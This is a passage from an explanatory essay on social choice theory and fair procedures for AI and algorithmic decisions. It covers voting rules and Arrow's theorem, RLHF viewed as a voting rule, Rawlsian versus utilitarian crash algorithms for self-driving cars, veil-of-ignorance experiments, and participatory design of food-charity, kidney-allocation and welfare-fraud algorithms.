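Any of the three policies can thus be called the public's choice, though with unequal justification. Plurality picks a policy that 60 of the 100 citizens rank last. The runoff eliminates the one policy that would have beaten either of the others in a direct vote. Both rules ignore most of the information on the ballots, which is the main argument for Borda in Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025). Critics say that Borda favours bland options that many people can tolerate over distinctive ones with devoted supporters. But broad tolerance seems more important than devoted support for a rule that everyone on the road must live with.

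### Arrow's theorem and the replies to it

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule for three or more options can satisfy a set of conditions that look modest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists four of them. The rule must handle any coherent set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must place it higher too. No single person may dictate the result. The collective ranking of two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The entry notes that Arrow also required the result to be a proper ordering, never a cycle.

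Plurality fails the independence condition. In the example, it ranks passenger priority above pedestrian priority. If the 25 supporters of fewest injuries had ranked it last instead of first, pedestrian priority would have won by 60 to 40, even though no voter had changed their preference between pedestrian and passenger priority. Fewest injuries acts as a spoiler by drawing first-choice votes away from pedestrian priority.

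A different change of opinion creates a problem for the other two methods. Suppose the 35 supporters of pedestrian priority decide that a car should follow a fixed priority, even the wrong one, rather than count injuries. They now rank passenger priority second and fewest injuries third. Passenger priority then beats fewest injuries by 75 to 25, fewest injuries still beats pedestrian priority by 65 to 35, and pedestrian priority still beats passenger priority by 60 to 40. Pairwise majority voting therefore produces a cycle with no winner.

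The Borda count still gives an ordering, with passenger priority on 115 points, pedestrian priority on 95 and fewest injuries on 90. But pedestrian priority has moved ahead of fewest injuries, even though no citizen changed their relative ranking of those two.

Social choice theorists have responded by giving up one condition or another, such as the requirement that a rule handle every conceivable set of rankings. In the original example, all 100 citizens treat fewest injuries as a compromise between two extremes, and nobody ranks it last. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when voters agree on how to order the options from one extreme to the other, and each prefers options closer to their favourite, pairwise majority voting always produces a winner, apart from ties. The cycle appeared only when 35 citizens ranked the compromise last. Noothigattu and colleagues avoid the problem in a similar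 way, since their summary model can generate only well-behaved sets of rankings, but this may remove real divisions of opinion before the vote.

In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, the economist Eric Maskin (2025) instead argues that the independence condition is too strict, because it stops a rule from responding to how strongly people feel. The 35 citizens who changed their ballots placed another policy between pedestrian priority and fewest injuries, which is some evidence that they see a wide gap between the two. Maskin proposes a weaker condition that lets a rule use such evidence but still prevents spoilers. He proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies it along with several other conditions that nearly all voting rules meet. His proof assumed a continuum of voters, and Barokas and Nitzan (2025) extended it to finite electorates in *Borda rule and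 arrow's independence condition in finite societies*.

However, the gap between two options on a ballot also depends on which other options the list's author includes. Suppose an official adds a fourth policy that is almost identical to pedestrian priority but slightly worse, and every citizen ranks it just below the original. First place is now worth three points, and pedestrian priority beats fewest injuries by 195 points to 190. The citizens' views of the three original policies have not changed, and pairwise majority voting would still choose fewest injuries.

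The same weakness matters in the training of chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, people compare pairs of responses, a model learns to score responses from those comparisons, and the developer trains the chatbot to earn high scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores, this method ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count. Chatbots readily produce many paraphrases of one answer, and the number of paraphrases in the training data can change the scores. When developers first reduce each comparison to its majority verdict, as some do, the method instead ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win (the Copeland rule).

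### Deciding which policies are acceptable

A voting rule usually picks one winner, but a regulator may only need to know which policies the public would accept, and can leave the final choice among those to engineers or legislators. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues study this problem, which they call collective consent, in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026). Each person rates the options and states which ones they find acceptable. The result may be one option, several, all or none.

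They propose three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it imposes a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. The simplest rule uses only the first reason and sets a threshold, such as acceptance by half the population. Dong and colleagues prove that threshold rules are the only ones that meet some basic fairness requirements and under which the verdict on each option does not depend on the others. But a threshold cannot distinguish scattered, mild opposition from a united minority that considers an option the worst.

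To protect such minorities, they adapt a rule from the economist Hervé Moulin and call it the disapproval veto core. A group can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and they all agree that enough of the other options are better. A smaller group must prefer more of the options to the one it wants to block. For example, a group with 40 per cent of the population must prefer more than 60 per cent of the options.

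Suppose each of the 100 citizens in the original example finds their last choice unacceptable and the other two policies acceptable. Sixty of them accept pedestrian priority, so it passes a threshold of half. But the 40 who reject it all prefer the other two policies, which make up two-thirds of the options. That is more than the required 60 per cent, so the 40 can block it. The 60 who reject passenger priority can block that policy in the same way. Only fewest injuries remains, because nobody objects to it.

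The disapproval veto core gives every group the power to exclude a share of the options equal to its share of the population. Moulin had shown that any rule giving groups more power than this would sometimes exclude every option. Dong and colleagues prove that, given some further conditions on how groups block options, any rule that protects minorities in a sharply divided society and identifies the group responsible for each exclusion must exclude at least everything the disapproval veto core excludes.

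The rule's weakness is that people who reject an option cannot block it together if they disagree about what would be better. In data from nine surveys about real elections, typically only 4 per cent of voters approved of the least popular candidate that the rule let through. Doubling every group's blocking power would let any majority exclude what it rejects, but it would also double the power of every small group.

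Dong and colleagues' preferred compromise, the approval-weighted veto core, compares the size of the group with the number of people who accept the option. If everyone outside a group of *s* people in a population of *n* accepts it, the group can exclude a share *s*/(*n* − *s*) of the options. That share is close to the group's share of the population when the group is small, and rises to all of the options as the group approaches half the population. A group whose members all rank a policy last of three would need 34 of the 100 citizens to exclude it under the original rule, 17 if the rule doubled everyone's power, and 26 under the compromise. Dong and colleagues also show how to combine the compromise with a form of pairwise majority voting to respect all three reasons for exclusion. In particular, if some options are acceptable to everyone, only those remain.

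Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets, one of which used preference weights that researchers had estimated for 137 people from Moral Machine dilemmas. In each of the 60 cases built from these weights, at least one policy was acceptable to everyone, but a simple majority threshold also allowed policies that some people rejected. Nobody had asked these people which policies they would accept. Dong and colleagues inferred the answers from the weights, so the apparent unanimity may depend on the cutoff they chose for counting a policy as acceptable.

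### Honest answers and protection from harm

All these rules rely on the preferences people report, and some people can gain by misstating theirs. The runoff in the example gives the 40 supporters of passenger priority their worst outcome, pedestrian priority. If eight of them falsely name fewest injuries as their first choice, passenger priority falls to 32 votes and drops out. Fewest injuries then wins the final round by 65 to 35, which all 40 prefer to pedestrian priority. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misstating their preferences.

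Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, look for strategyproof ways to set the values of an AI system. Like Noothigattu and colleagues, they assume that a person judges an outcome by a weighted sum of its features. They summarise a system by its impact, a list of how much of each feature its decisions deliver on average, compared with choosing at random. To calculate a person's benefit from the system, they multiply the amount of each feature delivered by the person's weight on that feature, then add the results.

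Suppose one setting of the fleet's software has an impact of 2 on passenger safety and −1 on pedestrian safety. Carla, who weights passengers at 3 and pedestrians at 1, gets a benefit of 6 − 1 = 5. Dev, who has the opposite weights, gets 2 − 3 = −1, and would be better off if the cars decided at random. A second setting has impacts of 1.2 and −0.4, which give Carla 3.2 and Dev 0. The first setting has the higher total benefit, 4 compared with 3.2, but only the second leaves nobody worse off than they would be under random decisions.

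The paper's main theorem describes the set of all impacts a system could have. When the system faces a finite list of decisions, this set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents, and every impact in it corresponds to some setting of the model. Finding the best system is therefore a standard linear optimisation problem, even though a model's internal settings relate to people's welfare in a complicated way.

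Wojtowicz and colleagues use this result to prove that a system is strategyproof if people vote separately on each type of decision and extra votes for one side never hurt that side. Such a vote records which side a person is on but not how strongly, so nobody gains by exaggerating. One version, random dictatorship, picks a person at random for each decision and does what that person would choose. A single model can match the average effects of random dictatorship, either exactly or as closely as the designer likes, by varying its responses.

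Random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel, so if most people slightly prefer one option and a few strongly prefer another, it will usually follow the majority. The loss of total welfare in such cases has no upper limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in real preference data on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and the Moral Machine, where the loss was limited.

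They also prove that RLHF has the same average effect as answering each question by randomly picking one of the people who supplied the comparisons and following that person's choice. The proof assumes that the system faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. A group that supplies few of the comparisons will then have little influence on how the system behaves.

A designer can instead maximise total welfare subject to a floor, such as requiring that no one be worse off than under random choice. The solution maximises a weighted total that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. In data from 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses, RLHF, random dictatorship and maximising total welfare without a floor all left some people worse off than under random choice. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, mostly because of the protection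 given to a small number of people.

These guarantees depend on the features in the model. If people care about something the features leave out, a system could meet every floor and still harm them. Somebody must also choose the floors and decide how much each person's welfare counts. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that this concentrates power in whoever makes those choices, but point out that developers who use RLHF already hold such power when they decide whose comparisons to collect.

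## Programming the rule people would agree to under fair conditions

If most of the public shares the Moral Machine visitors' preference for sparing people of high social status, a voting rule will build that preference into the car's programming. An alternative to polling is to work out which rule people would accept under fair conditions and program the car to follow it. This approach relies on hypothetical agreement, and whether such agreement can justify anything is a separate dispute.

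The argument for programming the rule people would agree to under fair conditions starts from the bias in their actual judgments. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) argues against training machines on human judgments, because people favour those who are familiar or related to them and overlook how their actions affect people far away, and because many societies have approved of slavery and torture. He also objects to the Moral Machine's questions about executives and homeless people, which he thinks measure discrimination, as questions about the victims' religion would. His own method ignores occupation and status. It can use age and body size, but only because these affect a person's chance of surviving a crash.

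Fair conditions also remove bargaining power. In a real negotiation over crash risk, a carmaker can hire lawyers and threaten to take its factories elsewhere, while pedestrians have no organisation to speak for them. The theorist can give both sides equal standing in a hypothetical negotiation.

The method doesn't require large numbers of people to take part. Once someone has described the fair conditions, an engineer can derive the rule and apply it to dilemmas that nobody has judged. Critics can check each step. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) add that people can understand and debate a principle more easily than a large dataset of choices about particular cases.

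### The veil of ignorance and the worst-off person

Rawls's fair conditions are the veil of ignorance, which hides people's own circumstances from them. They still know general facts about human needs, psychology and economics, and they know they will want what Rawls calls primary goods, which people need whatever else they want from life. Leben lists these as life, health, opportunity and essential resources. Each person tries to do as well as possible, but nobody can tilt the rules in their own favour because they don't know which rules would benefit them.

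Rawls argued that people behind the veil of ignorance would use the maximin rule, short for "maximise the minimum". They would look at the worst-off person under each option and choose the option where that person does best. The rule permits inequality. If everyone has 10 units of some good under one system, and people have between 15 and 40 under another, they would choose the second. Rawls thought they would be this cautious because they have no basis for estimating their chances of ending up in any particular position, and a bad gamble could leave them with an intolerable life.

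Rawls designed his principles for the basic institutions of a society. Philosophers disagree about whether private corporations count as basic institutions, according to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*. Leben goes further and applies maximin to single decisions by machines.

### Leben's collision algorithm

Leben published his algorithm in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The car first identifies everyone at risk, the actions open to it, and each person's probability of survival under each action. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) breaks the rest into three steps:

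1. Find the lowest survival probability under each action.
2. Choose the action whose lowest probability is highest.
3. If actions tie, set the tied values aside and compare the next-lowest ones. If no values remain, choose at random.

Suppose a car with one passenger must either swerve into a wall or continue towards five pedestrians.

| Action | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance | Lowest chance | Average number of survivors |
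|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 50% | 99% | 50% | 5.45 |
| Go straight | 99% | 60% | 60% | 3.99 |

The car goes straight because the worst-off person then has a 60 per cent chance of surviving instead of 50 per cent. On average, about 1.5 more people die than if it did not. The number of pedestrians doesn't affect the choice, so the car would still go straight if there were fifty of them, although about 19 more people would then die on average.

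Small changes in the estimates can reverse the decision. If the manufacturer strengthened the cabin enough to give the passenger a 61 per cent chance of surviving a crash into the wall, the car would swerve. The stronger cabin would therefore lower the passenger's chance of surviving this dilemma from 99 per cent to 61 per cent.

Jesse Kirkpatrick raised a similar problem in *Slate*, complaining that crash software could penalise motorcyclists for wearing helmets, since a car forced to hit one of two riders would hit the better protected one. Leben replies that such dilemmas are so rare that helmets will always be worth wearing. He also argues that the outcome is not unfair, because the software does not target anyone and a rule that people would choose from a fair position is fair by definition. The rarity of these dilemmas answers the worry about incentives, but his argument about fairness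 depends on whether people behind the veil would choose maximin.

In his 2019 book, Leben changed how the algorithm handles ties. Suppose swerving would certainly kill the passenger, going straight would certainly kill all five pedestrians, and anyone the car avoids has a 99 per cent chance of surviving. The 2017 version set aside every tied value at once, which left the two actions equal, so the car chose at random. The later version, called leximin, sets aside one tied value at a time. After it removes one death from each side, swerving has no deaths left and going straight has four, so the car swerves. Leben made the change after realising that the old version could rank two outcomes equally even when one was better for somebody and worse for nobody.

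Under leximin, the number of people harmed therefore matters only when the harms are exactly equal. If the pedestrians had a 1 per cent chance of survival instead of none, the car would go straight again. Real sensors cannot estimate survival that precisely, so measurement error could determine whether one person or five people probably die.

Leben also extends the rule to ordinary driving, where the car compares many possible paths several times a second. It rates the harm each person would suffer in a collision, using factors such as speed, angle and protection. If hitting a cyclist would cause harm rated 10 to the passenger and 80 to the cyclist, a rule that adds up harm scores the path 90. Leben's rule scores it 80, the harm to the worst-off person, and a rule that considers only the passenger scores it 10. The car then steers further away from paths with higher scores. Leben predicts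 that adding up harm would lead to fewer collisions overall, while his rule might lead to fewer fatal ones. He proposes testing this in simulations of millions of interactions.

### Average welfare instead of the worst case

The economist John Harsanyi accepted the veil but rejected maximin. In his version, people behind the veil assume they have an equal chance of being anyone, and each tries to maximise their own expected welfare. Harsanyi (1975) argues in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that this leads to a utilitarian morality, and that maximin leads to absurd decisions. For instance, someone who followed maximin in private life would turn down a good job across town because the journey carries a tiny risk of a fatal accident.

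Harsanyi's reasoning is persuasive in the crash example. A person with an equal chance of being any of the six people has about a 91 per cent chance of survival if the car swerves and about 67 per cent if it goes straight, so even someone who cared only about their own life would want the car to swerve.

Leben agrees that this follows if people behind the veil know how many others are in each position. He responds by proposing a "thick" veil that also hides the numbers. People then know that somebody will be a passenger and somebody a pedestrian, but cannot calculate their chance of being either. Leben thinks this secures more complete cooperation because nobody can dismiss a bad position as unlikely.

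Leben's other reply concerns exploitation. Suppose two people get 2 units each if they cooperate, but one can get 1,000 by exploiting the other, who gets nothing. Harsanyi's rule, which maximises average welfare, favours exploitation, while maximin favours cooperation. Leben believes that morality exists to solve problems of cooperation, so he considers this a failure of Harsanyi's rule.

In the crash example, the choice to go straight depends more on hiding how many passengers and pedestrians there are than on maximin's pessimism. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists maximin and three other rules for choosing without known probabilities. The principle of indifference treats the possibilities as equally likely, minimax regret minimises the most a person could lose by choosing wrongly, and Hurwicz's criterion weighs the best outcome against the worst. If the chooser knows only that there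 are passengers and pedestrians, all four rules favour going straight. Under the principle of indifference, for example, an equal chance of being a passenger or a pedestrian gives an average survival of 79.5 per cent for going straight and 74.5 per cent for swerving. Swerving is the better choice only when the chooser knows that five of the six people are pedestrians.

A car's sensors can count the pedestrians, so its designers would need a moral reason to discard the count. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the whole disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi is also moral, and that neither made a technical mistake about rational choice. In his view, Rawls's refusal to use probabilities expresses ideals of autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's use of equal chances expresses an ideal of impersonality.

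The philosopher Geoff Keeling rejects Leben's algorithm and points to differences between Leben's version of the veil and Rawls's. Survival is a primary good, but Keeling doubts that a probability of survival is one. If it is not, the people behind Leben's veil are choosing between gambles, and the algorithm treats the probabilities in those gambles inconsistently. It ranks a pedestrian with a 60 per cent chance of survival as better off than a passenger with a 50 per cent chance, but ignores the chooser's probability of being a pedestrian. If the chooser considered only the worst possible outcome, the two actions would tie, since somebody might die either way.

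Keeling also uses the Archimedean property, a condition from the standard theory of rational choice. Suppose someone prefers no injury to a broken leg, and a broken leg to death. The condition requires that, if the chance of death is small enough, this person would rather risk death and otherwise escape unhurt than accept a certain broken leg. Someone following maximin would choose the broken leg even if the chance of death were one in a trillion.

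A defender of Leben could compare what each individual stands to lose instead of appealing to what a self-interested gambler would choose. Swerving lowers the passenger's chance of survival by 49 percentage points, while going straight lowers each pedestrian's by 39. The passenger therefore has a stronger complaint against swerving than any single pedestrian has against going straight. This is a better defence of the result, but the defender must give up the claim that self-interest behind the veil leads to it. The comparison also gives no weight to the fact that five people have the weaker complaint.

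A regulator who adopted either rule would have to defend it to people who reject the philosophy behind it. Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, argue that many proposed crash rules, including Leben's, rest on one comprehensive moral doctrine, while citizens of a liberal democracy reasonably hold many incompatible ones. They recommend Rawls's later idea of public reason, which requires political rules to rest on moral commitments that all reasonable citizens share. Keeling points out that public acceptance is not enough, because the public might accept an immoral rule. Brändle and Schmidt try to address this by starting from shared commitments and working them into a coherent system. Theorists cannot do this alone, because finding out what citizens share requires evidence about real people.

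### What people chose behind a veil

Weidinger and colleagues tested which principle people choose for an AI assistant when they do not know their own position. In five online studies with 2,508 participants in total, each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees with the assistant's help. Each player had a field, and some fields had far more trees than others. Harvesting more trees earned a larger bonus. The participant chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players in the richer fields. Some participants chose behind a veil of ignorance, before they learned which field they had, while those in the control group already knew.

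| Study | Participants | Version of the task | Effect of the veil on the odds of choosing to help the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Described in text and charts | 9.3 times higher |
| 2 | 890 | Same as study 1, with a larger sample | 2.6 times higher |
| 3 | 891 | Played as a real-time game | 2.2 times higher |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 times higher |
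| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | No significant effect |

The two large studies give the most reliable estimates, and their effects were much smaller than the first study's. Study 5 suggests that the wording mattered. When participants saw only charts of who would get what, without a phrase about disadvantaged players, the researchers could not establish that the veil made a difference.

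The researchers then assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In study 2, some participants had chosen to help the worst off but would now have gained from the other principle. Of these, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 per cent of the control group. Among participants who had chosen to maximise the harvest and would now have lost by it, only 29 per cent of the veil group and 33 per cent of the control group kept theirs. These results give some support to Rawls's prediction that people would still endorse their choice after the veil lifted. However, the extra round was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by keeping their principle.

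These choices count against Harsanyi as a prediction of behaviour. Participants knew that their field was one of four, assigned at random, so the larger total harvest also offered the larger expected bonus. Most people behind the veil still chose to help the worst off. Caution does not seem to be the main reason. In study 1, attitudes to risk explained 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness explained 51.2 per cent. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, and anyone who had just helped the disadvantaged would find it natural to call that fair.

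Even if fairness did drive the choices, the experiments do not confirm Rawls's derivation. He meant the veil to lead self-interested people to fair principles, but these participants seem to have cared about fairness already. They also had only two principles to choose from, and Weidinger and colleagues note that people in some earlier experiments favoured a mixture, with a guaranteed minimum for everyone and as large a total as possible above it. Choices about virtual trees, made for a small bonus, are also little evidence of how many lives people would give up to improve the worst-off person's chances in a crash.

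### Approximating an agreement when time is short

Leben's algorithm reduces the fair agreement to one formula. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that an AI system estimate what the affected people would agree to, and put more effort into the estimate when more is at stake.

They define the ideal agreement as the one that well-informed, rational negotiators would reach with unlimited time. One way to calculate it is the Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies the parties' gains over having no agreement and picks the option with the largest product. An agreement that gives two people gains of 4 each scores 16, while one that gives them 9 and 1 scores 9, despite the larger total. If anybody gains nothing, the product is zero.

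An AI system can rarely calculate this, so Levine and colleagues give it a set of cheaper methods. It can simulate a negotiation using models of the people involved. It can also imagine what would happen if everyone acted on a proposed rule. The cheapest method is to apply a stored rule that an earlier negotiation produced. The system should choose the method with the highest expected value of

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ − C,

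where each Δu is one person's gain from the resulting decision and C is the cost of the method. Suppose a stored rule would yield a product of 10 at a cost of 1, and a simulated negotiation would yield 14 at a cost of 6. The rule is better, by 9 to 8. If the stakes are ten times higher and the costs stay the same, the simulation wins by 134 to 99.

Treating rules as rough substitutes for negotiated agreements also helps a system recognise exceptions. A town might ban noise after 10 p.m., but if every affected neighbour has agreed to a late New Year's Eve party, the purpose of the ban no longer applies, and the system could allow the party.

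Levine and colleagues tested the idea by giving four language models 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file when the colleague is unreachable. Following the usual rule was right in the easy half of the cases, while in the hard half breaking it would benefit everyone, including the person it protected. Models told to follow rules used little computation but did poorly on the hard cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but used the most computation. Models told to pick a method for each case fell in between, with high accuracy on the easy cases and more computation on the hard ones. But the researchers wrote the answer key, and for the hard cases they based it on what a simulated negotiation would recommend. The experiment therefore shows that models can follow the method, but not whether real people would agree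 with the answers.

The Nash solution also brings back some of the bargaining power that the veil removes, because it measures each party's gains from what they would have without an agreement. Two people dividing 10 units get 5 each if both would otherwise have nothing. If one could get 4 units alone and the other nothing, the first gets 7 and the second gets 3. Car buyers who dislike a crash rule can keep driving their old cars, but pedestrians cannot easily avoid the roads, so a Nash agreement between them could favour passengers. Levine and colleagues allow for other definitions of the ideal, such as the rule that nobody could reasonably reject.

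A self-driving car has no time to simulate a negotiation during a crash, so it would apply a rule worked out in advance, which its designers would revise when traffic or public values changed. Levine and colleagues do not expect simulations to be enough for every revision. They consider negotiation between real people especially important in new situations that involve many parties, and they leave open how a system should decide when to consult people.

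## Designing allocation systems with the people they affect

Negotiation between real people is easiest to organise when designers can identify the people their algorithm affects. A food charity, for example, knows which pantries it supplies and who drives for it, and a city knows who receives its welfare benefits. Designers can then build the system together with the people who will use it or be affected by it, an approach called participatory design. It began in Scandinavia in the 1960s as a way for workers to help plan their own jobs and workplaces.

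### Why not ask everyone?

A poll counts every answer equally, however little the respondent has at stake. Suppose a city of 100,000 adults votes on how a charity should distribute surplus food, and 5,000 of them depend on that food. All 5,000 want it to go where need is greatest. Of the other 95,000, 60 per cent mildly prefer the shortest delivery routes. The short routes win by 57,000 votes to 43,000, even though most of the people who voted for them neither receive the food nor deliver it.

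Affected people also know things that designers miss. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes software that Boston commissioned to set school start times. Its developers wanted to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other values and constraints that mattered to the community. Residents objected, and the city never adopted the schedule.

People who agree on a principle may still disagree about how to quantify it. In earlier research that Lee and colleagues describe, some groups thought it fair to hand out tasks at random. Others wanted everyone's preferences satisfied to a similar degree, and still others wanted to count working time as well. When surveys ask about imaginary dilemmas, designers still have to translate the answers into a real system. Lee and colleagues, who cite Rahwan's society-in-the-loop as a forerunner, wanted the affected people to set the real system's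 priorities.

People in a negotiation can also reject the choices they are offered, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine could choose whom the car killed but had no way to ask for slower cars.

### A food charity's algorithm

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects food that shops and canteens would otherwise waste. When a donor calls, a dispatcher picks a recipient, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day one dispatcher handles more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and a fifth of the recipients received 70 per cent of the donations.

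The charity wanted software that would lighten this work and spread the food more fairly. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so sending food to the neediest places could mean longer drives for volunteers. The staff were unsure how to balance need against driving distance.

Lee and colleagues spent a year designing the algorithm with 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one. Three worked for the charity, eight for recipient organisations and six for donors. The other six were volunteer drivers. All but one of the participants were white. The people who ate the food did not take part. The charity had no contact details for them, and earlier interviews suggested they rarely knew where the food came from, so the researchers relied on pantry staff to represent their interests.

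Each participant first spent an hour comparing 40 to 50 pairs of invented organisations and choosing which one in each pair should receive a donation. The organisations differed in their distance from the donor, their number of clients, how recently and how often they had received food, and the income, poverty and food access of the neighbourhoods they served. Software used these choices to estimate how much weight the person gave to each factor, with the same kind of model that Noothigattu and colleagues fitted to Moral Machine visitors.

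Participants could then write their own scoring rule. Fifteen people completed every stage and compared their two models without being told which was which. Ten chose the model the software had learned from their choices, and five chose the rule they had written.

The two methods sometimes produced different priorities for the same person, and offering both let that person choose between them. One member of the charity's staff wrote a rule that favoured poor neighbourhoods, but her choices between pairs favoured short drives. She kept the learned model because she thought it more realistic. A pantry director kept his own rule, although it predicted only 76 per cent of his choices and the learned model predicted 90 per cent, because he believed policy should follow principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

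The participants also decided how much each group's opinion should count. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. They favoured the staff, who knew the whole operation. Each group's members share its votes equally, so out of 100 votes a staff member has about 15 and a recipient organisation's representative has 3.

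In a hypothetical example of how the models vote, a supermarket offers a carload of bread that three pantries could take. A dispatcher's model subtracts 1 point per minute of driving and adds 0.2 points per percentage point of poverty and 2 per week since the pantry's last donation. A pantry worker's model subtracts 0.4 points per minute and adds 0.5 per percentage point of poverty and 1 per week.

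| Pantry | Drive | Poverty rate | Weeks since last donation | Dispatcher's score | Pantry worker's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 10 minutes | 10% | 1 | −6 | 2 |
| River | 20 minutes | 30% | 6 | −2 | 13 |
| Mill | 35 minutes | 50% | 8 | −9 | 19 |

The dispatcher's model ranks River first, Hill second and Mill last. The pantry worker's ranks Mill first, then River, then Hill. Suppose the other staff models produce the same ranking as the dispatcher's, and everyone else's produce the same ranking as the pantry worker's. The software adds up the rankings with the Borda count (two points for a first place, one for a second). River gets the bread with 146 points, against 108 for Mill and 46 for Hill, because the participants gave the staff nearly half the votes. If the four groups had equal votes, Mill would win by 150 to 125.

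The software only recommends, showing a dispatcher up to twelve organisations with their scores and each group's average ranking. In this case the dispatcher would see that recipients, volunteers and donors all put Mill first, and could send the bread there instead. The charity's staff kept the final say on every donation, and no other group could block one.

*WeBuildAI* reports a simulation in which the researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 real donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

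| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Inequality between organisations (0 = all equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate of the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

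The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, without lengthening the drives. Some of the evenness probably came from simply using a computer. Dispatchers tended to remember the organisations they had recently supplied, and choosing recipients at random lowered the inequality score to 32, but random choice would not have favoured poor areas. The researchers did not test an algorithm designed by the charity's staff alone, so the simulation does not show how much of the improvement came from consulting everyone else. They planned to try the system in the field next.

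The staff also learned from the process that several volunteers' models gave as much weight to need as to short drives. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. Most participants came to think better of the charity, but one volunteer trusted it less because she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, which mattered most to her.

Lee and colleagues think participants could gain little by misstating their priorities, since each model votes on many donations that nobody can predict. This seems too optimistic for the recipient organisations. A pantry's size and neighbourhood stay the same from one donation to the next, so a large pantry could expect to gain by weighting size heavily, but with 3 votes in 100 it could not gain much.

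### Remaking the kidney waiting list

The method used to decide who is offered a donated kidney in the United States affects far more people. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) reported that about 115,000 people were hoping for a transplant. In *Voices in the Code* (Russell Sage Foundation, 2022), the scholar David G. Robinson describes how patients, surgeons, data scientists, public officials and advocates developed the current method between 2004 and 2014.

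The old rules relied heavily on waiting time, so a kidney that might last for decades could go to someone with only a few years to live, while a young patient received one that would soon fail. The committee responsible for the rules first considered ranking patients by the extra years of life a transplant would give them. This would have gained the most years from a scarce supply, but it would have pushed older patients far down the list. Patients and doctors objected at public meetings and in written comments. The committee then considered matching most kidneys to recipients of a similar age, but dropped the idea because it risked breaking the law against age discrimination.

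The compromise applies the original idea only to the 20 per cent of kidneys that should last longest, which go first to the 20 per cent of adult patients who should live longest after a transplant. For the other kidneys, waiting time still counts for most of the ranking. The new rules also count waiting time from the start of dialysis, even if the patient joined the list later. This helps patients whose doctors were slow to refer them, a group in which Black patients are overrepresented.

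Researchers simulated the proposals and estimated which patients would gain or lose, so participants could argue about consequences as well as principles. But patients had no veto, because the board of the national transplant network adopted the rules under federal oversight. Objectors had to persuade the board or appeal to the law.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that doctors and patient groups widely praised the result. They say the only serious limitation was the time it took, which they put at 20 years, twice the period that Robinson's history covers. Even ten years is a long time for patients who need a kidney, and the old rules applied throughout.

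### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud algorithm

The charity's participants and the transplant patients disagreed about how an allocation system should work, but both groups needed one. Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients about a system that many of them did not want at all.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers already reviewed every application for welfare benefits and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped an algorithm could flag fewer applicants and choose them more accurately. It also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal in which officials using an algorithm wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud.

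Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* obtained the Smart Check model and its test results, which they described in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. It learned from 3,400 past investigations which characteristics to treat as suspicious.

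In autumn 2021 city employees presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represented recipients' interests. After three meetings, the city had cut the number of characteristics and removed some that could introduce bias, including age. The members still objected to the whole project, and in March 2022 they wrote that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. They called it "disproportionate", since only about 3 per cent of the applications the algorithm would have scored were fraudulent.

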